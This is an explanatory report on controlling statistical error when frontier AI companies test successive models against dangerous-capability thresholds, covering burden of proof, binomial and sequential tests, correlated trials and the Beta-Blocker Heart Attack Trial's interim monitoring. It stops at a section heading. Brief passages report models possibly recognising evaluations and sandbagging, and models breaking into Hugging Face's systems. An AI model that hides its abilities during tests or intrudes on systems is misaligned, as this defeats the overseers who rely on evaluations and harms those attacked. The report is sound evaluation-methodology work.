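# Controlling error when successive AI models are tested against fixed capability thresholds

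## What a threshold determination is and which errors build up over releases

AI companies test each new frontier model, one at or near the limit of current ability, for skills that could help someone cause mass harm. The usual worries are that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or automate AI research. The company compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. The company must make the same decision for the next model, often within weeks, and each time it relies on a limited number of imperfect tests. Even if it decides well on any single model, it may still make a serious mistake over a long series. Statisticians who run clinical trials have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they also examine data repeatedly and must set in advance how often they are willing to be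 wrong.

Companies set out their thresholds in frontier AI safety policies, public documents that also describe how the companies will test models and act on the results. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, dates the first version of its policy to September 2023 and lists version 3.4 as in force since July 2026. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers.

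Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares capability thresholds with thresholds based on training computing power or on risk. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. A limit on the probability and size of harm would come closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate those numbers well. Capability is easier to assess than risk and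 a better guide to danger than computing power, but the Forum listed how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

A determination is the decision a company records about one model and one threshold. The company can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the company cannot show that it has not. One release can produce many determinations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for three models released together in July 2026, records nine, because it classifies each model in three areas: High in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

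### From threat model to decision

A threshold determination starts with a threat model, a plausible route from the model's abilities to severe harm. A company cannot let a novice build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so it uses proxy tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common designs. A company can compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. It can test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Or it can simulate a large part of the threat by giving novices a harmless version of the task, with and without the model, and comparing their results.

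Every proxy for risk is inexact and can overstate or understate it. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separates a model's hazardous knowledge from its resistance to misuse. Measuring only knowledge overstates the risk, because a model may have the knowledge but refuse to share it. If only resistance is measured, the risk is understated, because a model that refuses most requests can still give usable instructions on the few it answers.

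The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools, computing time and extra training to draw out a model's full ability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the skill of the user. Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "pass@5" results among the methods in use, where a task usually counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score about 20% with one attempt per task and 67% with five, if the attempts are independent.

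Testers also try to remove the model's refusals, reasoning that a determined attacker would find a way around them. The Forum reports that developers keep low-refusal versions for this purpose. But elicitation has no natural end point, and people outside the company keep finding better methods after release. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in the world. The Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or giving the test results an expiry date.

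Then the testers score the model and compare the score with a cut-off, which is often based on the performance of human experts. If novices using the model do much worse than experts on the key tasks, the company concludes that the bottleneck is still in place. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this assumes danger begins only near expert level. The decision still requires judgement, because most thresholds are described in words rather than as scores. Experts weigh the proxies against each other, look for signs of weak elicitation and add a safety margin, and then someone with authority decides. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

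Error can enter at any of these steps, but an ordinary statistical test accounts for only one kind, the random variation in scores around the average that the same test would give if repeated endlessly. A badly chosen proxy or a careless prompt shifts that average, and repeating the test will not reveal the shift.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a company decides that a model has reached a threshold if it completes at least 20% of a certain class of tasks. A new model is tested on forty of these tasks and completes four, or 10%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 3% to 24%. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The model's true rate may therefore be above 20%.

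The same test result can call for opposite decisions, depending on the company's null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data make it hard to maintain. One possible null is "this model is at or above 20%". A model at exactly 20% would complete four or fewer of the forty tasks in about 8% of tests. If the company has set its error rate (how often it is willing to reject a true null) at 5%, then 8% is too high and it cannot clear the model. If the null is instead "this model is below 20%", four successes out of forty give no reason to doubt it, and the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

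| Starting presumption | Who needs the evidence | Error the company limits directly | Error that depends on the test's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous until shown otherwise | Whoever wants to clear the model | False clearance: a model at or above the threshold passes as below it | False alarm: the company treats a model below the threshold as having reached it |
| Safe until shown otherwise | Whoever wants to add safeguards | False alarm | False clearance |

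Power is the probability that a test reaches the positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. Under the first presumption, the positive conclusion is that the model is below the threshold. In the example, the company can clear a model only if it completes three tasks or fewer. A model with a true rate of 5% will be cleared 86% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 10%, which is half the cut-off, will be cleared only 42% of the time. In the remaining cases the company has to say that it cannot rule out a crossing. If its policy then requires safeguards, the practical result is the same as a false alarm.

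Companies' policies differ in what evaluations must show, though a reader could easily mistake them for the same commitment. In an older version of Anthropic's policy, excerpted by METR, the company tests whether a model is far enough below the thresholds for the company to be confident in its existing safeguards, so the evidence must show that the model is below them. Amazon's policy applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, which requires evidence of the crossing.

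The burden of proof can also shift unintentionally. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi require evidence that a capability is absent, and their null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at or above a stated rate. They applied this approach to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A company that treats a low score on an underpowered test as clearance has adopted "safe until shown otherwise", whatever its policy contains. It is also relying on two premises that *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies behind many safety arguments: that a model which does not show an ability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker forms of a dangerous ability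 before the ability itself. Weak elicitation undermines the first premise and delays the warning expected under the second.

Developers have recently moved toward the stricter presumption, at least in biology and cybersecurity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several developers now say their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of risk in these fields. This does not necessarily mean they have shown that their models have the capability.

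### Repeated looks and new releases

A company may examine one model many times before it decides. It may test checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. It may rerun a test because scores vary; OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 Instant warned that values may differ slightly from those published at an earlier model's launch. It may also test again with better tools and more time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that a model previously thought to be possibly at the company's Critical cybersecurity threshold had been found to reach it after further evaluations. Each such analysis is called a look, and all the looks bear on the same hypothesis about the same model. The more looks a company takes, the more likely it is to reach a conclusion by chance alone.

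Each new model brings a new hypothesis, because it may be above the threshold when its predecessor was below. An error about one model is therefore separate from an error about another, and testing one perfectly does not prevent a mistake about the next. These hypotheses now arrive quickly. OpenAI published four safety documents in six weeks: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Not every update needs a full set of determinations, but at that pace a series of twelve would take about five months.

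Where to draw the line between a look and a release is partly a choice. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power on each answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company generally uses one set of safety results for both, and tests the Pro setting separately where it thinks the extra computing power could change the risk. Checkpoints raise the same difficulty because training continues after the test, so the released model is not quite the one the testers saw.

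Policies use triggers to decide when a model needs a new assessment. Anthropic's older policy called for a comprehensive one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power on automated tests, or after six months of accumulated improvements in technique. Google DeepMind reassesses a model after meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. METR (2025) wrote an example framework with separate trigger points for lighter and full evaluations. For counting errors, it seems most sensible to treat each company decision about which safeguards a model will have as one hypothesis, and each thing the company examined before deciding as a look at that hypothesis.

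### Which error accumulates

If twelve successive models are all truly below a threshold, and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance of at least one is therefore 46%. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection (here, a false alarm) in a set of tests.

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of thresholds as well as the number of models. The GPT-6.2 document includes separate evaluations for four thresholds: High and Critical in biology, Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement. Twelve models, each below all four thresholds, would give 48 opportunities for a false alarm, raising the chance of at least one from 46% to 91%. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. For a single threshold, the chance would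 stay at 5% if a common fault caused every false alarm, so that either all twelve models triggered one or none did. It could reach 60% if no two false alarms ever coincided.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. It is a natural figure under "safe until shown otherwise", where the company limits false alarms directly. Under the other presumption, the rate depends on the test's power. In the forty-task example, a model at a quarter of the cut-off fails to clear 14% of the time, so the chance that at least one of twelve such models fails to clear is 83%.

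The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the safeguards stay on afterwards. Companies have reason to keep safeguards they have already built, and Anthropic carried the expanded biological safeguards of two earlier models over to Claude Opus 5.5. When safeguards stay on, a single false alarm burdens every later model until someone reopens the question. If abilities keep rising, though, a later model will cross the threshold and warrant the safeguards, so the false alarm harms the company and its users only until then.

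False clearance works differently because it can happen only when a model is at or above the threshold, so testing more models below it adds no risk. If the procedure misses 20% of models at or above the threshold, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing two such models in a row is 4%, and the chance of missing three is 0.8%. Once the company detects a crossing and keeps the safeguards on, later models give it no new chances to falsely clear one.

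That reassuring result depends on independence, and here independence is hard to believe. The same team usually tests successive models with much the same tasks and prompts. If its elicitation is too weak to bring out the ability in the first model, it will probably be too weak for the second. In the extreme case the 20% is the chance that the method is inadequate, and the probability of missing both models stays at 20%. For cases in between, write *p* for the miss rate and *r* for the correlation between the two misses:

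P(both missed) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5 the result is 12%, three times the figure for independent misses.

Like weak elicitation, sandbagging can lower scores across successive releases. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and hold back (sandbagging). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes, among the limitations of its case on misalignment, that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes and that models may have stronger covert capabilities. If one generation of models can do this, the next probably can too. A steady shortfall from any of these causes has much the same effect as setting the cut-off too high. The company eventually detects that the threshold has been crossed, but only after ability has risen by the size of the shortfall, and running the same tests more often would not reveal the crossing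 sooner.

Catching the second model does not undo the release of the first. The earlier model stays in use under the weaker safeguards unless the company reconsiders its decision. If the company published the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, it cannot recall them. A company that did not carry safeguards forward from one release to the next would also lose all the protection that repeated testing provides. If twelve models were above the threshold and each had an independent 20% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one false clearance would be 93%.

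### Models at the threshold, and testing until one passes

These sums assume that each model lies clearly on one side of the threshold, but some models do not. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic placed that model below the threshold too. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on these tests, and Anthropic reasoned in part that it had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. That inference is reasonable, but it makes both determinations depend on the same judgement. If Anthropic was wrong about the importance of those weaknesses, it was probably wrong about both models.

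For models very close to the threshold, no test can make both false alarms and misses rare, because the probability of an alarm changes smoothly with a model's ability. If that probability is 30% for a model exactly at the threshold, it is also about 30% for a model just below, where an alarm is false. The test then misses a model just above the threshold about 70% of the time. The two error rates add up to about 100%, however large the test is. A series of models that stays near the threshold will therefore produce mistakes. If each of twelve models has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm, at least one alarm is almost certain.

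The usual solution is a margin. The company sets a second line below the threshold and commits to rarely clearing a model at or above the threshold and rarely raising an alarm about a model below the lower line. Between the two lines, it accepts either answer. This is fairly reasonable, because a model just above a threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below. However, a company that treats every doubtful result between the lines as a crossing of the threshold will switch on its safeguards early, perhaps by several releases.

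Close calls also tempt people to test again. Suppose a model at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing a clearance test by luck. If the company repeats the test and stops at the first pass, the chance of clearing the model rises to 23% with five independent attempts and exceeds 50% with fourteen. This can happen without bad faith if the team looks for faults in the test only after a worrying score.

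Repeating a test with stronger elicitation differs from rerunning it unchanged. If testers find a prompt that gets the model through a hard task reliably, they have learned that it can do the task, even if earlier methods failed. Trying more methods is therefore a good way to find a dangerous ability, but repeated failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Rerunning a noisy test unchanged gives no reason to discount earlier scores, whether high or low, so the company should fix the number of reruns beforehand and report them all.

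### What the errors cost

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to err on the side of testing too many models in depth, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. This is sound advice about testing, but it does not settle the final determination, where erring on the side of caution means applying a full set of safeguards, a much greater burden than another round of tests. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its classifiers, the automated filters on Claude Fable 5.1, would continue to block some benign uses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Strict filters also turn away some defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct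 more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. Most of the harm from such an attack would fall on people who had no part in the threshold determination, whereas most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the company and its customers. That is a reason for caution about letting the company alone decide how to weigh these harms against each other.

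Let *q* be the probability, after all the testing, that the model is at or above the threshold, and suppose a false clearance is *R* times as bad as a false alarm. Stronger safeguards are then worth having when *q* is greater than 1/(1 + *R*). If the two errors are equally bad, the company should strengthen safeguards when *q* is above 50%. If a false clearance is 19 times as bad, it should do so when *q* is above 5%. Two people who agree that a model has a 10% chance of being at or above the threshold will still disagree about the safeguards if one puts *R* at 5 and the other at 20.

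## Testing whether one model lacks a dangerous capability

Testing can lower *q*, the probability that a model is at or above the threshold, by an amount that depends on how many trials the testers run and what they count as a trial. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note that evaluators easily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. They propose treating the absence of a capability as a claim about the model's success rate. The evaluator chooses a safety level, *p*₀, runs *n* independent trials, counts *k* successes and asks whether the data justify concluding that the true success rate is below *p*₀.

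"Absent" therefore means "rarer than *p*₀", and whether that is rare enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, an attacker who makes 59 independent attempts and can recognise a success has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Keeping that chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts would require a success rate below about 0.005%. Someone has to make this judgement about the threat before the statistical analysis can begin.

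### The binomial test and its power

The null hypothesis is that the true rate is *p*₀ or higher. The evaluator calculates how often a model at exactly *p*₀ would do as badly as this one did, or worse:

P(*k* or fewer successes) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*₀ⁱ · (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to place *i* successes among *n* trials. The result is the p-value. If it is 5% or less, the evaluator rejects the null and concludes that the rate is below *p*₀. A model with a rate above *p*₀ is even less likely to produce so few successes than one at *p*₀, so the false clearance rate cannot exceed 5%.

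With no successes, the sum reduces to (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. For a safety level of 5%, this is 5.1% after 58 trials and 4.8% after 59, so clearing a model takes at least 59 trials with no successes. A safety level of 1% requires at least 299 such trials, and 0.1% requires at least 2,995.

Fifty-nine trials make a poor test, though. A model with a true rate of 1%, a fifth of the safety level, gets through them without a success only 55% of the time. Larger tests can allow a few successes, and they clear safe models more reliably:

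| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model at 2% | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% | 74% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% | 92% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 93% | 99% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% | over 99% |

Every row in the table keeps false clearance at or below 5%. The table omits a forty-task evaluation because even a model that failed every task could not be cleared at this safety level.

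Many evaluators instead report a score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. When a model fails every task, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point at 0%, so three failures appear to rule out the capability as firmly as three thousand. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

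Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the approximate Wilson interval, and regard the exact binomial interval as too wide. This is good advice for ordinary error bars, but I would be more careful about following it when clearing models. A one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound falls below 5% after 52 trials without a success, yet a model with a true success rate of 5% would pass that test 6.9% of the time, so a company that has promised to keep its false clearance rate below 5% needs the exact test.

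### Stopping early

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt the sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s that checks the evidence after every trial. They report that it cuts the average number of trials by as much as 40% when a model lacks the capability, without weakening the guarantees. The evaluator picks two rates to compare, here 5% and 1%. After each trial, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far at a 1% rate by their probability at a 5% rate.

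1. Before testing, set the limits. To keep false clearance at or below 5%, the upper limit is 1/0.05, or 20. To keep the chance of failing to clear a model at 1% to no more than 10%, the lower limit is 0.10.
2. Start the ratio at 1.
3. After each failure, multiply the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. After each success, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. If the ratio reaches 20, conclude that the rate is below 5%. If it falls to 0.10, stop without clearing the model. Otherwise run another trial.

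A model that never succeeds passes after 73 trials. Each success takes about 39 more failures to offset, so a model with one success passes after 113 trials and a model with two passes after 153. A second success within the first 24 trials ends the test without clearance. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 108 trials on average, roughly 30% fewer than the 153 in a fixed-length test with similar power.

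*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, notes that the saving shrinks in close cases. At a true rate near 2.5%, the effects of successes and failures on the ratio roughly cancel out, and a single test can run well past 153 trials. The evaluator therefore needs to set a maximum number of trials and a verdict for tests that reach it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. Its sequential tests needed 78% fewer trials, but they tested whether an AI agent's performance had dropped after a change, not whether a capability was absent.

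Early stopping is valid only under a rule designed for it. Someone who ran the ordinary binomial test after every trial and stopped at the first pass would falsely clear more than 5% of models at the safety level. If a model succeeds only rarely, testing may also end before its first success. The software in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore requires an interval five times narrower when estimated performance is below 1%. This appropriately delays stopping, but the factor of five is a default setting and does not by itself guarantee a particular false clearance rate.

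### Several capabilities at once

Suppose a company tests one model against four thresholds, with a 5% false clearance rate for each. Whether it needs to correct for multiple tests depends on how it will use the results. It needs no correction if it will release the model under ordinary safeguards only when all four tests clear it. A wrong release would then require a test to clear the model of a capability it has, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, this rule makes it harder to clear a model that lacks all four capabilities. With 59 trials per capability, a model with a 1% success rate on all four would be cleared by every test only 9% of the time, if the tests are independent. With 153 trials each, it would be cleared 75% of the time.

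If each clearance switches off a separate set of safeguards, the errors add up. If the tests are independent, a model exactly at all four safety levels would have up to an 18.5% chance of at least one false clearance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of capabilities, which gives 1.25% for each and raises the minimum number of clean trials from 59 to 86. It works whether or not the tests are independent.

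To apply Simes's correction, the evaluator sorts the four p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5% respectively. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the evaluator rejects the claim that the model has all four capabilities. That conclusion is too weak to act on because it does not identify which capability is absent. Yosef Hochberg built a procedure on Simes's test that does, and it clears the model of all four capabilities whenever the largest p-value is 5% or less. If each of the four tests had 59 clean trials, Hochberg's procedure would therefore clear the model of all four capabilities, while Bonferroni's would not clear it of any. Unlike Bonferroni's procedure, Hochberg's assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

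### When sixty runs are not sixty trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but evaluators have a strong incentive to break that assumption by rerunning existing tasks, which costs far less than creating good new ones. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, while Bhardwaj puts a complex agent run at $5 to $15.

Take 60 runs, all failures, made up of ten tasks with six runs each. If they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 4.9%, just enough to clear a 5% safety level. But a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. Write *m* for the runs per task and *ρ* for the correlation between runs of the same task. The design effect, a standard correction from survey sampling, is then

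1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

With six runs per group and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect is 3.5, so the 60 runs carry about as much information as 17 independent trials. With 17 trials, the zero-success formula gives a higher upper bound on the success rate, about 16%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against that last step, because the design effect corrects a variance and 17 is not a real count of trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task and gives an upper bound of about 12% in this example. Under either method, the model no longer passes. Rerunning the same ten tasks would hardly help, because with this correlation they can never be worth more than 20 independent trials. Running 59 different tasks once each would do much better, unless they are variations on a few templates.

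Whether reruns count also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Rerunning ten tasks can measure performance on those ten very well, but a claim that a model lacks a capability nearly always concerns the wider set, where the number of tasks matters most. The statistical models developed for NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) also estimate each question's difficulty and divide the variation in scores among its sources.

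Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur cites the document Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than individual responses. A reader can estimate that the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%, but cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users encounter. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none that gave the correlation.

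### A clean sheet against one observed harm

The binomial test ends in a yes or a no. A likelihood ratio shows how far a result should move *q*. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Kaur applies it to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and compares an elevated harm rate with one half as high. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, Kaur's figures convert to these factors:

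| Elevated rate | Lower rate | No harms in 520 prompts | Exactly one harm in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 3.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.5 times in favour of the elevated rate |
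| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.95 times in favour of the elevated rate |

If the elevated rate is 1%, testers would expect about five harms at that rate. Seeing none is strong evidence for the lower rate, and even seeing one is reassuring. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, they would expect no harms at either rate, so seeing none is almost no evidence, while seeing one nearly doubles the odds of the elevated rate. When the elevated rate is about 0.13%, seeing no harms and seeing one are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

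These factors can be weighed against the harm from each kind of error. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a clean result in the top row lowers the probability of the elevated rate to 6.8%. When a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, stronger safeguards are worth having at any probability above 5%, so they are still warranted here. If a false clearance is 100 times as bad, Kaur calculates that a company starting from even odds needs 915 clean trials at an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

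Existing benchmarks are mostly large enough for the top of that range but far too small for the bottom. Kaur audited eight, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. These benchmarks mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how skilled it is, but the same arithmetic applies to any count of rare successes.

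Kaur treats the question of whether a model can do something at all separately. If testers can reproduce a dangerous output and false positives are rare, that is close to decisive evidence that the model has the capability, and no feasible number of clean trials is equally strong evidence that it lacks it. The binomial test, however, can clear a model after three successes in 153 trials. That is defensible when the threshold concerns reliable help, but when a single success could cause the harm, three successes should be enough to conclude that the model has the dangerous capability.

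### What the guarantee leaves out

The most serious objection is that the binomial guarantee covers only tasks like those in the test, attempted with the testers' prompts and tools, whereas a capability threshold concerns what people could do with the model in the world. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that reading a benchmark score as capability is an inference that rests on a theory of capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen as an example of a proxy for building a bioweapon. Adding a thousand such questions would narrow the confidence interval but would not make the test a better proxy.

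Elicitation leaves a similar gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the security company Irregular, found that models succeed more often on hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. A model with a success rate below 5% on a small budget may therefore exceed 5% on a larger one.

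Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove part of the objection in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They show that random sampling can establish a model's average performance on a stated distribution of tasks, whatever the model's internal workings, but that no comparable guarantee exists for claims about every possible input. In their proof, they compare two hypothetical models, one that fails on no input and one that fails on a hidden block of inputs, and show that an evaluator will usually see identical results from both. The same argument applies if the block contains the inputs that bring out a dangerous skill. For example, 40 binary digits can encode 1.1 trillion inputs, and 270,000 tests have at most a 25% chance of hitting a hidden block of one million. Users who choose prompts at random would almost never hit the block either, but attackers choose theirs deliberately.

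The theorem covers very broad classes of model, and real models may have more regular weaknesses. Wu and colleagues give a simple class for which random sampling detects any error. They advise stating the assumptions about the tasks under which a guarantee holds. An evaluator who follows this advice would replace "the model cannot do this" with a claim about a named population of tasks, a stated budget and a maximum rate. That claim is honest, but the company still has to argue that those tasks resemble the threat.

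Positive controls help testers interpret a failure to find a capability. Testers run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and record how often the procedure reveals it. Suppose a full red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones. One failed campaign then favours incapability by nine to one. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of incapable models, its failure is much weaker evidence. The campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. Controls do not solve sandbagging, since the reference model may reveal an ability that the new model hides.

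Evaluators can also leave a margin. If they think better elicitation could raise the success rate fivefold, they can protect a 5% safety level by testing against 1%, which takes at least 299 trials without a success instead of 59. The factor of five is a guess about future techniques, but stating it lets others challenge it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, rates arguments from inability as strong when the margin is large, citing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It considers such arguments unpromising for more capable systems. AISI likewise accepts them for systems with low enough capabilities and advises less confidence as results approach the threshold. A model that succeeds on 2% of trials has little margin below a 5% safety level, and more trials will mostly make the 2% estimate more precise.

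## Repeated looks at accumulating data: the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT) tested whether propranolol, a drug that blunts the effect of adrenaline on the heart, improved survival after a heart attack. It was one of the first large trials to use formal limits on what could be concluded from repeated looks at the data. Patients enrolled from 1978 to 1980 at 31 centres in the United States and Canada, according to *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (1993).

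In *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, Friedman, DeMets and Hardy describe a trial they worked on. Patients aged 30 to 69 joined 5 to 21 days after a heart attack and were randomly assigned to propranolol or a placebo. The planners aimed for 4,020 patients and enrolled 3,837. They expected about 17.5% of the placebo group and 13.8% of the propranolol group to die within three years. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size and accepted a 5% chance of declaring a difference if the drug had no effect.

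The trial was due to end in June 1982. Its independent monitoring committee planned seven looks at the data, roughly six months apart, and compared deaths in the two groups at each look using the logrank statistic. This statistic is the difference between the number of deaths observed in one group and the number expected if the drug had no effect, divided by the standard error of that difference. If the drug has no effect, the statistic will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 at a single look 5% of the time. The committee used a stricter boundary, which started very high and came down with each look.

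| Look | Deaths so far | Logrank statistic | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 77 | 2.23 | 3.86 |
| March 1980 | 126 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| October 1980 | 177 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| April 1981 | 247 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| October 1981 | 318 | 2.82 | 2.23 |

The death counts and test statistics come from *Survival Superiority Two-Sample*, a software exercise that uses the trial's data. At the first look, in May 1979, the statistic was below 1.96, the cutoff for an ordinary test at the 5% level. It was above 1.96 at every later look, so a committee using that cutoff could have stopped the trial at the second look, after 77 deaths.

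In April 1981 the statistic fell just short of the boundary. Timolol, a similar drug, had just been reported to cut deaths from 16.2% to 10.4% in a trial of 1,884 patients. The committee asked that the BHAT investigators be told of this result but recommended that their trial continue. BHAT's own data were not yet convincing, and other beta-blocker trials had given conflicting results. BHAT's patients were also all at least six months past their heart attacks, and nobody had shown that starting a beta-blocker that late helped.

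Six months later the statistic crossed the boundary, but the committee still debated whether to stop the trial. It considered conditional power, the chance of a significant final result given the data so far. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, calculate that even if propranolol had no effect in the remaining nine months, the final statistic would still have had about an 89% chance of exceeding 1.96. The timolol result also supported stopping, and the consent form had promised patients that the study would stop once a benefit was known. The argument for continuing was that people would take the drug for years, and a full-length trial would provide more evidence about long-term use and might persuade more doctors. The committee recommended stopping in a closely divided vote, and the trial's sponsor agreed. After an average of 25 months, 7.2% of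 patients on propranolol had died, against 9.8% on placebo.

### Why looking often inflates error

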